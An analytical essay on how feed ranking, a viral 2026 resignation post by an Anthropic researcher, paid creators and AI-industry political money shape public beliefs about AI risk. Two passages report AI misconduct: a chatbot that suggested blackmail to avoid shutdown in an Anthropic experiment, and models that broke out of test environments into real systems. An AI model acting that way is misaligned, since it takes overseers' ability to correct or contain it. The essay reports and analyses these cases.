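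Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, applied this method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. One added stories from credible news outlets, and another moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion. Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is tiny, and had no detectable effect on how much people knew about the news. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform could achieve more, partly because their browser extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

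The clearest evidence that engagement ranking can make beliefs less accurate comes from a laboratory experiment described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026). Nearly 500 people reacted to short argumentative posts on political and social topics. Around 1,000 others then reported their beliefs before and after reading feeds that the researchers had assembled from these posts in different ways. Readers found posts with high engagement interesting, high-quality and insightful, but these posts tended to leave them with more polarized and less accurate beliefs. The researchers also tried promoting posts likely to make beliefs more accurate, which partly worked, mainly on topics with a known answer.

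The results varied widely by topic, so the average is a poor guide to any one topic. Nobody can score a belief about extinction for accuracy, but researchers could score beliefs about the debate, such as what share of AI researchers say they are worried. A feed might well distort those beliefs.

### What people think other people think

Ranking can also change what readers think other people believe, which can affect how they act even if their own views stay the same. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in an office would support strict limits on AI, but each of them thinks only 20 would. Most of the 60 may keep quiet. If they learned the real number, many might speak up or sign a petition. The organisers of the 2023 and 2025 open letters were counting on something like this when they spoke of creating common knowledge.

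A feed can mislead people about this too, because the people who post and react most are rarely typical. An experiment on the social network Bluesky, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, gave 2,000 politically committed Americans one of three feeds for eight weeks in late 2024. Only 13.6% of participants engaged with toxic posts, and the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of that engagement. A feed that ranked posts by engagement showed up to 79% more moral outrage after the election than a chronological one.

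People with the engagement-ranked feed became about five points less accurate at judging what other users considered acceptable. After the election, they also perceived more dislike between political camps. Their own opinions on political issues did not become detectably more or less extreme. To the researchers' surprise, users underestimated their peers' tolerance of toxic political posts, so seeing more outrage does not always lead people to think that everyone approves of it.

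The experiment closest to AI risk concerns digital immortality, the use of chatbots or avatars to let people interact with someone who has died. Geber and Stahel (2026), in *Recommended to you*, showed 1,021 social media users in Switzerland an invented post that either endorsed or opposed the idea. The post was labelled as recommended by an online friend, by an algorithm, or by an algorithm because it was the "most read". A fourth group saw no label. Participants then rated how common it was for people in their own circle, and for social media users generally, to discuss digital immortality or act on it, and how far those people approved of doing so.

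The labels made no detectable difference to any of this. That is only weak evidence that recommendations have no such effect, because many participants seem to have barely noticed the label. Those told that a friend had recommended the post rated the statement that social contacts had recommended it only 3 out of 7 on average. Participants saw a single post on an imaginary platform, which is very different from months of scrolling. Geber and Stahel also asked whether other people discuss the technology and approve of engaging with it, not whether they think it is dangerous.

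People were more willing to discuss digital immortality if they believed that those around them discussed it or thought it important to discuss. Their beliefs about social media users in general were less strongly linked to their willingness. This is a correlation, and enthusiasts may assume that their friends share their interests. If the people around us do influence what we are willing to discuss, a worried colleague may do more to get a person talking about AI than many worried strangers in a feed.

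### How far this applies to AI risk

We can infer almost nothing from the conservative shift on X about which way a feed would move beliefs about AI. That would depend on whether the accounts it promoted warned people about AI or reassured them. Politics could affect those beliefs indirectly through party cues, but this effect could also go either way, since someone the algorithm led to conservative accounts might find Trump calling the fears a hoax or Steve Bannon demanding a ban on superintelligence.

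Another part of the X result may apply better to AI. In 2023 the algorithm showed people far fewer posts from news organisations and more from activists and entertainers. If it does the same for posts about AI, users will see less reporting and more campaigning, whichever side the campaigners are on. But X has changed its ranking many times since then, so researchers would have to measure this again.

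X is also only one platform. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that about 21% of US adults say they use it. Even if the algorithm moved all of them by five points on a question about AI, the national figure would change by about one point, too little for an ordinary poll to distinguish from chance. Laspra adds that journalists and politicians are very active on X and repeat its arguments elsewhere, so its influence may reach people who have never used it. Many people also come across AI on TikTok, which none of these experiments covered.

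Beliefs about AI might move more easily than beliefs about gun control, but this is less certain. Liu and colleagues suggest that recommendations could have more effect on less prominent issues, where opinions are less fixed. Many people have no firm view on existential risk, and research on source credibility found the largest effects among people without a prior attitude. The two exceptions in the YouTube experiments both concerned the minimum wage, which divides the parties less than gun control does, but another minimum-wage experiment found no such shift.

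The X experiment suggests the opposite. The feed seems to have changed views almost entirely among Republicans and independents, who were already more open to conservative messages, while Democrats' views hardly changed. By analogy, a feed full of warnings about AI might make worried people more worried without affecting anyone else. Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to be sure that the groups differed, and there is no comparable result for AI. As opinion on AI becomes more partisan, feeds may also be losing whatever ability they had to sway undecided people easily.

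### The missing experiment

A study of feeds and AI risk could borrow most of its methods from these experiments. Researchers could use a browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used to randomly assign X users to four groups. One group would keep its normal feed, one would see no posts about AI, one would see extra warnings about AI, and one would see extra reassurances. The added posts would be real ones from other participants' feeds. The researchers could also isolate the effect of ranking by assigning new X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed before they follow anyone.

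The survey should mix its questions about AI with questions on other topics so that participants can't guess its purpose. It would ask them to estimate the probability of extinction, and also ask about lost jobs, fraud, the policies they support, and the share of other Americans they think are worried. The researchers would need to record which posts people saw and which accounts they began to follow. They would then restore the normal feeds and repeat the survey two months later. If beliefs returned to their starting point except among people who had followed new accounts, that would support the explanation Gauthier and colleagues give for their results.

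Such a study would have to be large. Suppose estimates of the chance of extinction have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a shift of three points. They would need almost 1,600 people in each group, or about 6,300 altogether, though asking everyone the same question beforehand would reduce that number. The study would also have to be long. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study saw an average of 158 posts a day on X. If 1% of those were about AI, a person would see fewer than 80 in seven weeks.

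## What did the viral resignation post of September 2026 change?

In September 2026 a real warning about extinction reached a very large audience, but there was no control group against which to measure its effect. On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

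*Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces some of the later posts. In them, Coxon expected that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". He said the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press are afraid in private. He thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

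He accused the companies more of a reckless gamble than of breaking any particular rule. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that he described the companies' safety work as inadequate for the pressure it is under, but not as fake.

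### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied on X that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. His own estimate of the chance was ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

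Hubinger's own words were "within the next decade", but some accounts shortened this time span. The summary of paddo's blog post about the resignation, *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), gives his estimate as over 10% "this decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens by saying that three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans this decade, which is accurate for Coxon but not for Hubinger. The article later quotes Hubinger's own wording. The Next Web and *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, by the computer scientist and author Cal Newport, also use "within the next decade".

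"Within the next decade" most naturally means by about September 2036, whereas "this decade" ends at the close of 2029. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be only about 3% by then. Hubinger didn't say how he would spread the risk over time, so readers can't work out his figure for this decade from what he wrote.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", and that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to paddo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said "extreme caution" was needed now, and two OpenAI safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. Anthropic's official statement to CBS was blander and mentioned "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". OpenAI declined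 to comment to three news outlets.

The replies are much better evidence for Coxon's claim that people building AI believe it could kill everyone than for his claim that it really could. Hubinger and Marks are among the people building AI, so they can confirm the first claim directly. They are hardly independent witnesses for the second, because they are Coxon's colleagues and see the same unreleased models and internal documents. The Next Web similarly argues that Hubinger's figure is a personal probability for an unprecedented event, not a measurement.

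Even the first claim was only partly new. The heads of both companies had signed the 2023 extinction statement. According to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and Pachocki, had signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Anyone who had followed all this should have learned little from Coxon's thread, but most people hadn't followed it.

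### Amodei's reply

On 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", paddo reports. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a day earlier, raises Coxon's concerns about AI that improves itself and about the summer's hacking of Hugging Face.

Coxon and Amodei differ on the remedy. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon thought private companies should not make this decision on their own, but under Amodei's plan, as paddo describes it, Anthropic sets its own pace and invites outside evaluators to watch. Coxon had already described Anthropic's reasoning in his thread, writing that the company believes nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

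paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That seems right about the company's plans in the first week. It is probably too harsh about the longer run, because a legislator who wants strict limits on AI can now quote the head of a leading AI company agreeing with a man who resigned in protest at it.

### From X to television and the walk home from school

People heard about the resignation from news outlets as well as from X. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, according to paddo. The entertainment site TMZ published *A.I. Researcher Quits Job* (2026) before 7 a.m. California time the next day, with a link to the Journal's story. TMZ accurately quoted Coxon as saying that AI builders believe AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, but its headline presented this as certain: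 "Humanity's Toast By End of Decade!!!"

The story reached television that day, when PBS News Hour aired *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), a seven-minute segment about Coxon's warning. The presenter interviewed a reporter from the Wall Street Journal, which had broken the story, so viewers who had never used X could hear about the thread. Coxon gave interviews to Wired, Axios and CBS News, and by 17 September an Indian newspaper, the Free Press Journal, had profiled him in *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). All this coverage drew on one man's account and his colleagues' replies, so someone who saw it in five places had not seen five separate warnings.

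Later that month, CNN reported on parents who were seeing such warnings in their feeds. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, a mother of three in Washington, DC, who was scrolling through posts by AI insiders on her way home from dropping her children at school. She stopped a block from where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said. Kinder runs an organisation that studies AI's effects on jobs, so her feed probably contained more about AI than most parents' did. Although she already knew far more about AI than most people who saw the posts, her job hadn't prepared her for how they would feel.

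### What 169 million views means

Coxon's first post had more than 115 million views on 9 September, according to Axios, and over 150 million the next day, according to Fortune (2026). By 13 September, paddo counted 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts. So about two-thirds of the views in those five days came in roughly the first day.

Journalists soon treated the view count as a count of people or accounts. The summary of an Associated Press story, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), describes posts "seen by 100 million people", and Lichtenberg wrote of "over 100 million accounts on X". A view count is the number of times X says it displayed the post. Someone who scrolled past it, saw a friend's repost and then opened it could account for three views. At an average of three views per account, 169 million views would mean about 56 million accounts, and at ten it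 would be about 17 million. These accounts were all over the world, and some people have more than one. A view also doesn't show that anybody read the post, let alone the six that followed it.

Likes and reposts come closer than views do to counting the people who reacted, since an account can like a post only once. Coxon's post got one like for about every 210 views and one repost for about every 1,030. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", got roughly a million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours, or about one repost for every 200 views. Coxon's post drew far more reposts in total, but only about a fifth as many per view. It may have reached many people who don't care about AI safety, or X may have kept showing it to the same people. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different lengths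 of time.

### Why this post and not the earlier ones

Other insiders had resigned over safety with far less attention.

| Who resigned | When | Words from the post | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | About 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Companies are "gambling with our lives" | 169 million |

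The quoted words from Leike's and Coxon's posts differ, although Lichtenberg calls the posts "nearly identical". Leike complained about one company's priorities, which a reader could take for an office dispute, while Coxon told readers that they might die. Sharma's warning was grave but vague. The messages may therefore explain some of the difference.

Being an insider can't explain much of it, because all three men were insiders. Coxon was a less obvious authority than Leike or Sharma, since he had trained models and had moved to safety research only a week before he left. He says he had been at Anthropic for four months, though some critics say six weeks. His visible sacrifice set him apart. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving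 up the shares is evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right.

X's ranking could have helped the post spread, since it rewarded predicted replies far more than likes. Many users will want to argue about a post that says AI may kill everyone, with people at the lab replying that this is true. But the same formula ranked every other post on X that night, so it helps explain how a post could spread so quickly much more than why this one did. X had also changed its ranking many times since Leike's resignation, so identical posts might not have spread equally far in 2024 and 2026.

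paddo thinks the replies made the difference: earlier resignations had met silence from inside the building, and this time senior people confirmed the story. This is a good explanation of why journalists stayed interested. As an account of the view count it has a problem with timing, since Hubinger and the others may have replied because the post was already spreading. Hour-by-hour view counts from before and after Hubinger's reply would help to settle this.

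Lichtenberg puts more weight on the public mood. When Leike resigned, hardly anyone was protesting against data centres. By September 2026, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who are angry about their electricity bills may well be more willing to believe the worst of AI companies. But the trackers Lichtenberg cites show that opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and Sharma's resignation that February drew only about a million views. The backlash may have helped Coxon without being enough by itself.

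Chance probably mattered too. Lichtenberg describes two kinds of cascade. In an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible each time it comes up, whatever the evidence for it. In an information cascade, people copy others because so many seem to have made up their minds already. Either can start from something trivial, such as which large account reposts first, and can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who already hold a view privately feel able to say it once others do. That fits the AI researchers better than the public, since Hubinger, for one, already agreed with Coxon.

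Nobody can say how many of the 169 million views were due to the feed, the press or Coxon's insider status, because each depended on the others. The same thread from an unknown person outside the AI companies could have had almost no effect, because the Journal would have been very unlikely to give that person an exclusive, and without the press the thread might have stayed among people who already follow AI.

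### Politicians and the public

Politicians responded quickly. Within about 48 hours, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, but he had been drafting it before Coxon resigned, as paddo points out. Fortune complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and "unsure what to do next".

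This evidence doesn't show that the post changed public belief. View counts and senators' remarks don't measure what the public believes, and a new poll would have to repeat an earlier question to show a change. The best baseline for extinction is YouGov's spring 2026 poll, in which 45% of US adult citizens were concerned that AI will end the human race. The best baseline for jobs is Quinnipiac's March poll, in which 70% expected AI to mean fewer jobs.

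If YouGov repeated its question with another sample of about 1,100 people, the result would have to rise by four or five percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Five per cent of US adults is about 13 million people, so the post could have frightened several million Americans without causing a clear change in such a poll.

Even a detectable rise between spring and autumn would have several possible causes, because other events in those months could also have changed people's views. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Conservatives and liberals in the Engagious focus groups were horrified by one such incident in August, weeks before Coxon's thread. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders issued warnings a few days before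 the thread, and Amodei's essay came a few days after it. The Free Press Journal reported that two researchers had resigned from Google DeepMind over safety. President Trump was calling fears of an AI apocalypse a "hoax", which may have made some people less worried.

A poll that happened to be under way on 8 September would allow a cleaner comparison between people who answered in the two days before the thread and people who answered in the two days after. Most of those other events would be the same for both groups. The comparison would work only if the groups were alike, and they might not be, because people who answer a survey promptly can differ from those who need a reminder. The poll would also measure only the initial effect. The earlier research on persuasion suggests that about half of that effect might fade within weeks unless continuing coverage sustained it.

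### The dispute over publicity help

Some readers suspected from the start that somebody had organised the thread's success. They pointed to the Journal's 18-minute head start and to three AI policy accounts that quoted the thread within 15 minutes. Others called the whole episode a "psyop". paddo attributes the head start to an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish it. Someone who resigns in order to be heard has an obvious reason to arrange an embargo.

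A more specific allegation came on 24 September, when Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent people in AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had told Fox News that no third parties were involved. Pirate Wires's announcement, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the web forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, attributes the claim to unnamed "familiar sources". One of them, described as having direct knowledge, added that the firm had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

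Even if the report is accurate, it matters when the firm became involved. If it offered to handle the calls only after the thread went viral, it would have had nothing to do with the thread's success, and Coxon's denial could have been true when he made it. If the firm was already working for him when he spoke to Fox News, the denial was false. The claim about Soares, if correct, suggests that DEY. knew of the resignation beforehand. The Journal also knew beforehand, so advance knowledge does not show that DEY. wrote the announcement.

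Pirate Wires also says Coxon started the "panic" that largely produced the national debate about regulating AI, and argues that the public should therefore know who was behind him. That causal claim is as hard to establish as any other claim about the post's effects, but the case for disclosure doesn't depend on it. Readers judging Coxon's sincerity have reason to want to know who helped him and when. That information matters much less for assessing Hubinger's estimate, because a firm booking Coxon's interviews doesn't explain why his former colleagues, who still work at Anthropic, said publicly that he was right.

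## Who pays for messages about AI risk?

Coxon's critics wanted to know who had booked his interviews. Other groups buy an audience more directly, by sponsoring videos that creators make for their own followers. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, gets far more views this way than through its own YouTube channel. All the videos on that channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of SciShow, a science programme from the author and YouTuber Hank Green, drew 1.8 million.

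Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said it works with creators because there is a "massive awareness gap with the public" about the danger, and because people, himself included, get much of their information from creators. He is surely right about the second point, but many of those 1.8 million views probably came from people who watch SciShow whatever the subject, so the figure is better evidence of Green's popularity than of the appeal of ControlAI's message.

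### How a sponsored video works

A sponsor may pay for a one-minute advertisement inside an unrelated video or for a whole video on the sponsor's subject. The sponsor and creator usually agree on a fee, a date, the points the creator must cover and whether the sponsor sees the script first. How much the creator can change varies widely.

Under YouTube's definitions, a creator can publish a sponsored message without sharing the sponsor's opinion. Google's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* defines an endorsement as a video made for an advertiser that reflects the creator's opinions, beliefs or experiences. It defines a sponsorship as a video that a company has wholly or partly financed, and says sponsorships generally promote the company's brand, message or product.

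Green seems to have hosted a sponsored episode about AI risk without fearing extinction himself. His own view was "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'". He said in a statement that he wanted to expose his viewers to a variety of views on AI, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders and with someone who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

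The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder described an offer with much stricter terms in a YouTube video in September 2026. According to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary on who produces anxiety about AI, a lobbying firm offered her a high fee to say that AI was about to destroy humanity. The firm had already written the script, chosen the papers to cite and decided how frightened she should look, and it left her little room to change anything. It would not name its client, and she refused. Nobody has traced the money, so we can't tell from her account who was behind the offer or whether other creators accepted it.

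Some funders pay for creators' time and leave them fairly free to choose their message. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, required experienced creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's impact on society, which could mean automation at work or the risk of catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly posts about AI and jobs. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, has funded 30 projects since it launched a digital media programme in 2025.

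Even without a script, creators can learn from one another what works. At the Frame Fellowship's closing event, Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, described a video he had made about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

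A sponsor's wording also needs checking. ControlAI's main web page, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with the claim that "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". If this refers to the 2023 extinction statement, it overstates it, because someone could sign the statement while thinking nuclear war far more likely. A creator who repeats the claim may mislead a million people about what the experts signed.

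Campaigners see paying creators as a cheap way to reach people. In *The Creator Fellowship*, a pitch for a three-month paid programme for twenty people, Mox puts the return on AI safety videos at about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar. The Future of Life Institute says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month on creators. At Mox's rate, that would buy 12 million minutes of viewing a month, or just under three seconds for each adult in the United States. Actual viewing would be less evenly spread, and Mox has an obvious reason to choose a favourable figure.

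### Money for AI and against regulation

AI companies pay creators too, mostly to promote products. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, hoped to persuade influencers to adopt Copilot as their main chatbot and recommend it to their followers, according to Fortune (2025). He said this gave better value than traditional media, but offered no figures. Entrepreneur's *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* adds that some creators also get travel, event invitations and early access to tools. Creators promoting these products have little reason to mention extinction or job loss. Their videos could still affect beliefs about AI risk, because someone who watches a favourite creator enjoy using a chatbot every week may come to think of AI as harmless.

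Other campaigns are openly political. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It opposes rules that it thinks would constrain AI innovation. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the super PAC's offshoot, Build American AI, was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation.

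Build American AI also reportedly paid influencers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, citing an investigation by the magazine WIRED, says the campaign encouraged them to praise American AI and warn that China's progress could threaten jobs, privacy and national security. So people who complain about "doomers" may themselves be paying for warnings about AI, in this case about who builds it.

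A larger and less transparent operation came to light in November 2026. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that over 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to share articles about AI. The articles defended chip sales to China, attacked "AI doomers" or accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke". Across at least two dozen campaigns, only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. Most of the posts did not mention payment, though one was labeled an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI.

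The evidence comes from the links, which usually sent readers through a tracking address called mycreator.studio before they reached the article. Many also carried a tag naming Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. Urban Legend's 2023 terms promised creators a fee for each "conversion", such as a click or a sign-up. That gives creators a stronger reason to exaggerate than a flat fee does, because they earn nothing from a post that produces no conversions.

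This is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but much weaker evidence about who hired it. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests, but that does not show that Nvidia paid for them. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic is also not a neutral source, because it is linked to the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies. The headline *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) presents the payments as fact, although Model Republic had called them only likely.

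### Election advertisements that never mention AI

The largest sums go into elections, where AI money supports both sides of the regulation debate. Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) reports that Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants safety rules for AI, opposes Leading the Future and has received $40 million from Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million. The table compares the main election donations with what groups have reportedly paid for advertisements and creators. The figures for Microsoft's and Google's creator fees come from an anonymous CNBC source, cited in Aftermath's *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*.

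| Who pays | For what | Reported sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Leading the Future | $125 million | Koltai |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | Koltai |
| Future of Life Institute | Advertisements for regulation in key states | $8 million | Huxiu |
| Future of Life Institute | Creators' projects | $100,000 a month (planned) | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
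| Microsoft and Google | Partnerships with creators lasting several months | $400,000 to $600,000 each | Aftermath |
| Build American AI | Optimistic videos by creators | $5,000 each | Huxiu |

These sums are a poor measure of how much each side spends on changing beliefs about AI risk, because the donors were trying to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Groups funded by Public First Action ran advertisements both for and against Trump, depending on the audience. None of the advertisements that Koltai describes from either network mentions AI.

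*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores of New York. The networks became more cautious as the public turned against data centres. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to closely fought races in the general election.

The Future of Life Institute's campaign did mention AI, but it did so through a mother telling the story of her child's suicide. The institute may simply care about this harm as well as superintelligence, but its choice also fits the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about children did far better than messages about extinction.

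### What the viewer has to be told

US rules on product endorsements are fairly strict. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, expects anyone who endorses a product to disclose a "material connection" with the seller, such as a fee or a free sample, clearly enough that viewers will notice it. A creator paid by Microsoft to praise Copilot must therefore disclose the payment. *Turning Trust to Transactions* (2026), a study of YouTube creators who earn commission on products they link to, says that non-compliance persists despite the FTC's guidance and that nobody knows its full extent.

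The FTC's guidance covers the marketing of goods and services. A video urging viewers to support a ban on superintelligence, or to oppose state AI laws, sells neither, so the guidance usually won't cover it. Election law fills only part of this gap. The Federal Election Commission requires political committees to report their spending and to put a "paid for by" notice on many online advertisements. It has not required creators to tell viewers when a committee pays them to post, and most of its rules don't apply to messages that mention neither a candidate nor an election.

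An accurate label may still hide the original donor. Neither Build American AI nor Public First Action has to disclose who funds it. Citation Needed, which tracks political money from the technology industry, says that passing money through several such groups makes its source harder to see. Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action and, Sledge reports, stipulated that the money could not be spent on elections. Public First Action also funds super PACs and doesn't have to name its other donors, so outsiders can't easily check whose money went where.

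TikTok bans paid political content, including posts by creators, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found disclosures for a political campaign in the hidden section of the comments. The ban could discourage creators from disclosing payments, since doing so would mean admitting they broke the rule. The newspaper also describes companies that pay little-known creators small sums to publish hundreds of nearly identical posts, hoping that one goes viral. Viewers may mistake these posts for the independent opinions of ordinary people.

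### Do people notice the label?

People often don't recognise paid content, even when it is labelled. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed 242 people a news page containing a labelled advertisement written as an article. Only 17 of them (7%) recognised it as an advertisement. Recognition improved when the label used a plain word such as "advertising" or appeared in the middle or at the bottom of the page, where people were more likely to look. Those who recognised the advertisement generally thought less of it.

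*"This Post Is Sponsored"* (Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa, 2017) reports a similar reaction on Facebook. When a celebrity's post carried a sponsorship label, people were more likely to recognise it as advertising. That recognition made them trust the post less and be less willing to share it. Labels therefore seem able to reduce persuasion, but mainly among people who notice them. If only 7% of viewers noticed a label, and it halved the video's effect on them, the video's average effect would fall by less than 4%.

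Both experiments were about commercial advertising, and viewers may react differently to a nonprofit that has nothing to sell. Labels about who had written or recommended a message made little difference in the experiments by Gallegos and colleagues and by Geber and Stahel. None of these experiments shows how much viewers would discount an extinction warning labelled "sponsored by ControlAI", or a video against state AI laws labelled "sponsored by Build American AI". The second label might have very little effect, because viewers can't tell from the name who stands to gain.

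### What payment does to an endorsement

A paid statement is weaker evidence of the speaker's beliefs than an unpaid one, because some people will say things for a fee that they otherwise wouldn't. How much weaker depends on what the creator would have said without the fee. When someone who has warned about AI for years accepts ControlAI's sponsorship, the payment gives little reason to doubt their sincerity. But the fee probably explains the post if a creator who has never mentioned chip exports suddenly shares a tracked link praising Nvidia's sales to China. Hossenfelder's refusal shows that some creators turn down the money, though viewers rarely hear about refusals.

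Payment can distort what people hear even when every creator is sincere. Suppose ten creators each make one video a month about AI, and five of them are worried about it. A sponsor pays those five to each make four more a month. Warnings rise from half of the videos to 25 out of 30, or 83%, although nobody has changed their mind or said anything they don't believe. A sponsor who paid the other five instead would produce the same distortion in favour of reassurance.

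Sponsors want their messages repeated, which can mislead viewers who judge a claim by how many people make it. ControlAI expects that an average person must see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. Someone who hears three creators make the same point about AI in one week would need to know whether the same sponsor paid all three, but a "sponsored" label doesn't reveal that.

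## How does this influence differ from disinformation?

Whether a message about AI is disinformation depends more on whether it misleads people, and whether someone intends it to, than on whether its creator was paid, since a sponsored creator may believe the whole script and an unpaid one may be lying.

### Misinformation, disinformation, propaganda and bullshit

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it knows that. Disinformation is misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. In 1948 the *Chicago Tribune* announced "Dewey Defeats Truman" after an election that Truman had won. Many readers probably believed it, but the editors did too, so *What Is Disinformation?* (Fallis, 2015) treats the headline as an honest mistake. Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan's *Information Disorder* (2017), a report for the Council of Europe, adds the term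 "malinformation" for true information that someone shares to do harm, such as a leaked private email.

Disinformation can be true. Fallis tells the story of Saint Athanasius, whose pursuers failed to recognise him and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He truthfully replied, "Not far away." A campaign that publishes twelve real signatures but omits twenty-eight refusals can mislead people in the same way.

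Fallis also doesn't think disinformation requires an intent to deceive. He defines it as misleading information that "has the function of misleading", and he thinks information can acquire that function by benefiting its source. Some birds and squirrels give alarm calls when there is no predator, then eat the food that others leave behind. They probably don't understand they are deceiving anyone, but the food reinforces the habit. Fallis says something similar about people who sincerely spread conspiracy theories, because some websites gain readers by promoting them. By that reasoning, a creator who sincerely believes that AI is about to kill everyone, and whose audience grows with each exaggeration, could be spreading disinformation without lying. Most people hear the word as an accusation of dishonesty, though, so it seems clearer to reserve it for intentional deception.

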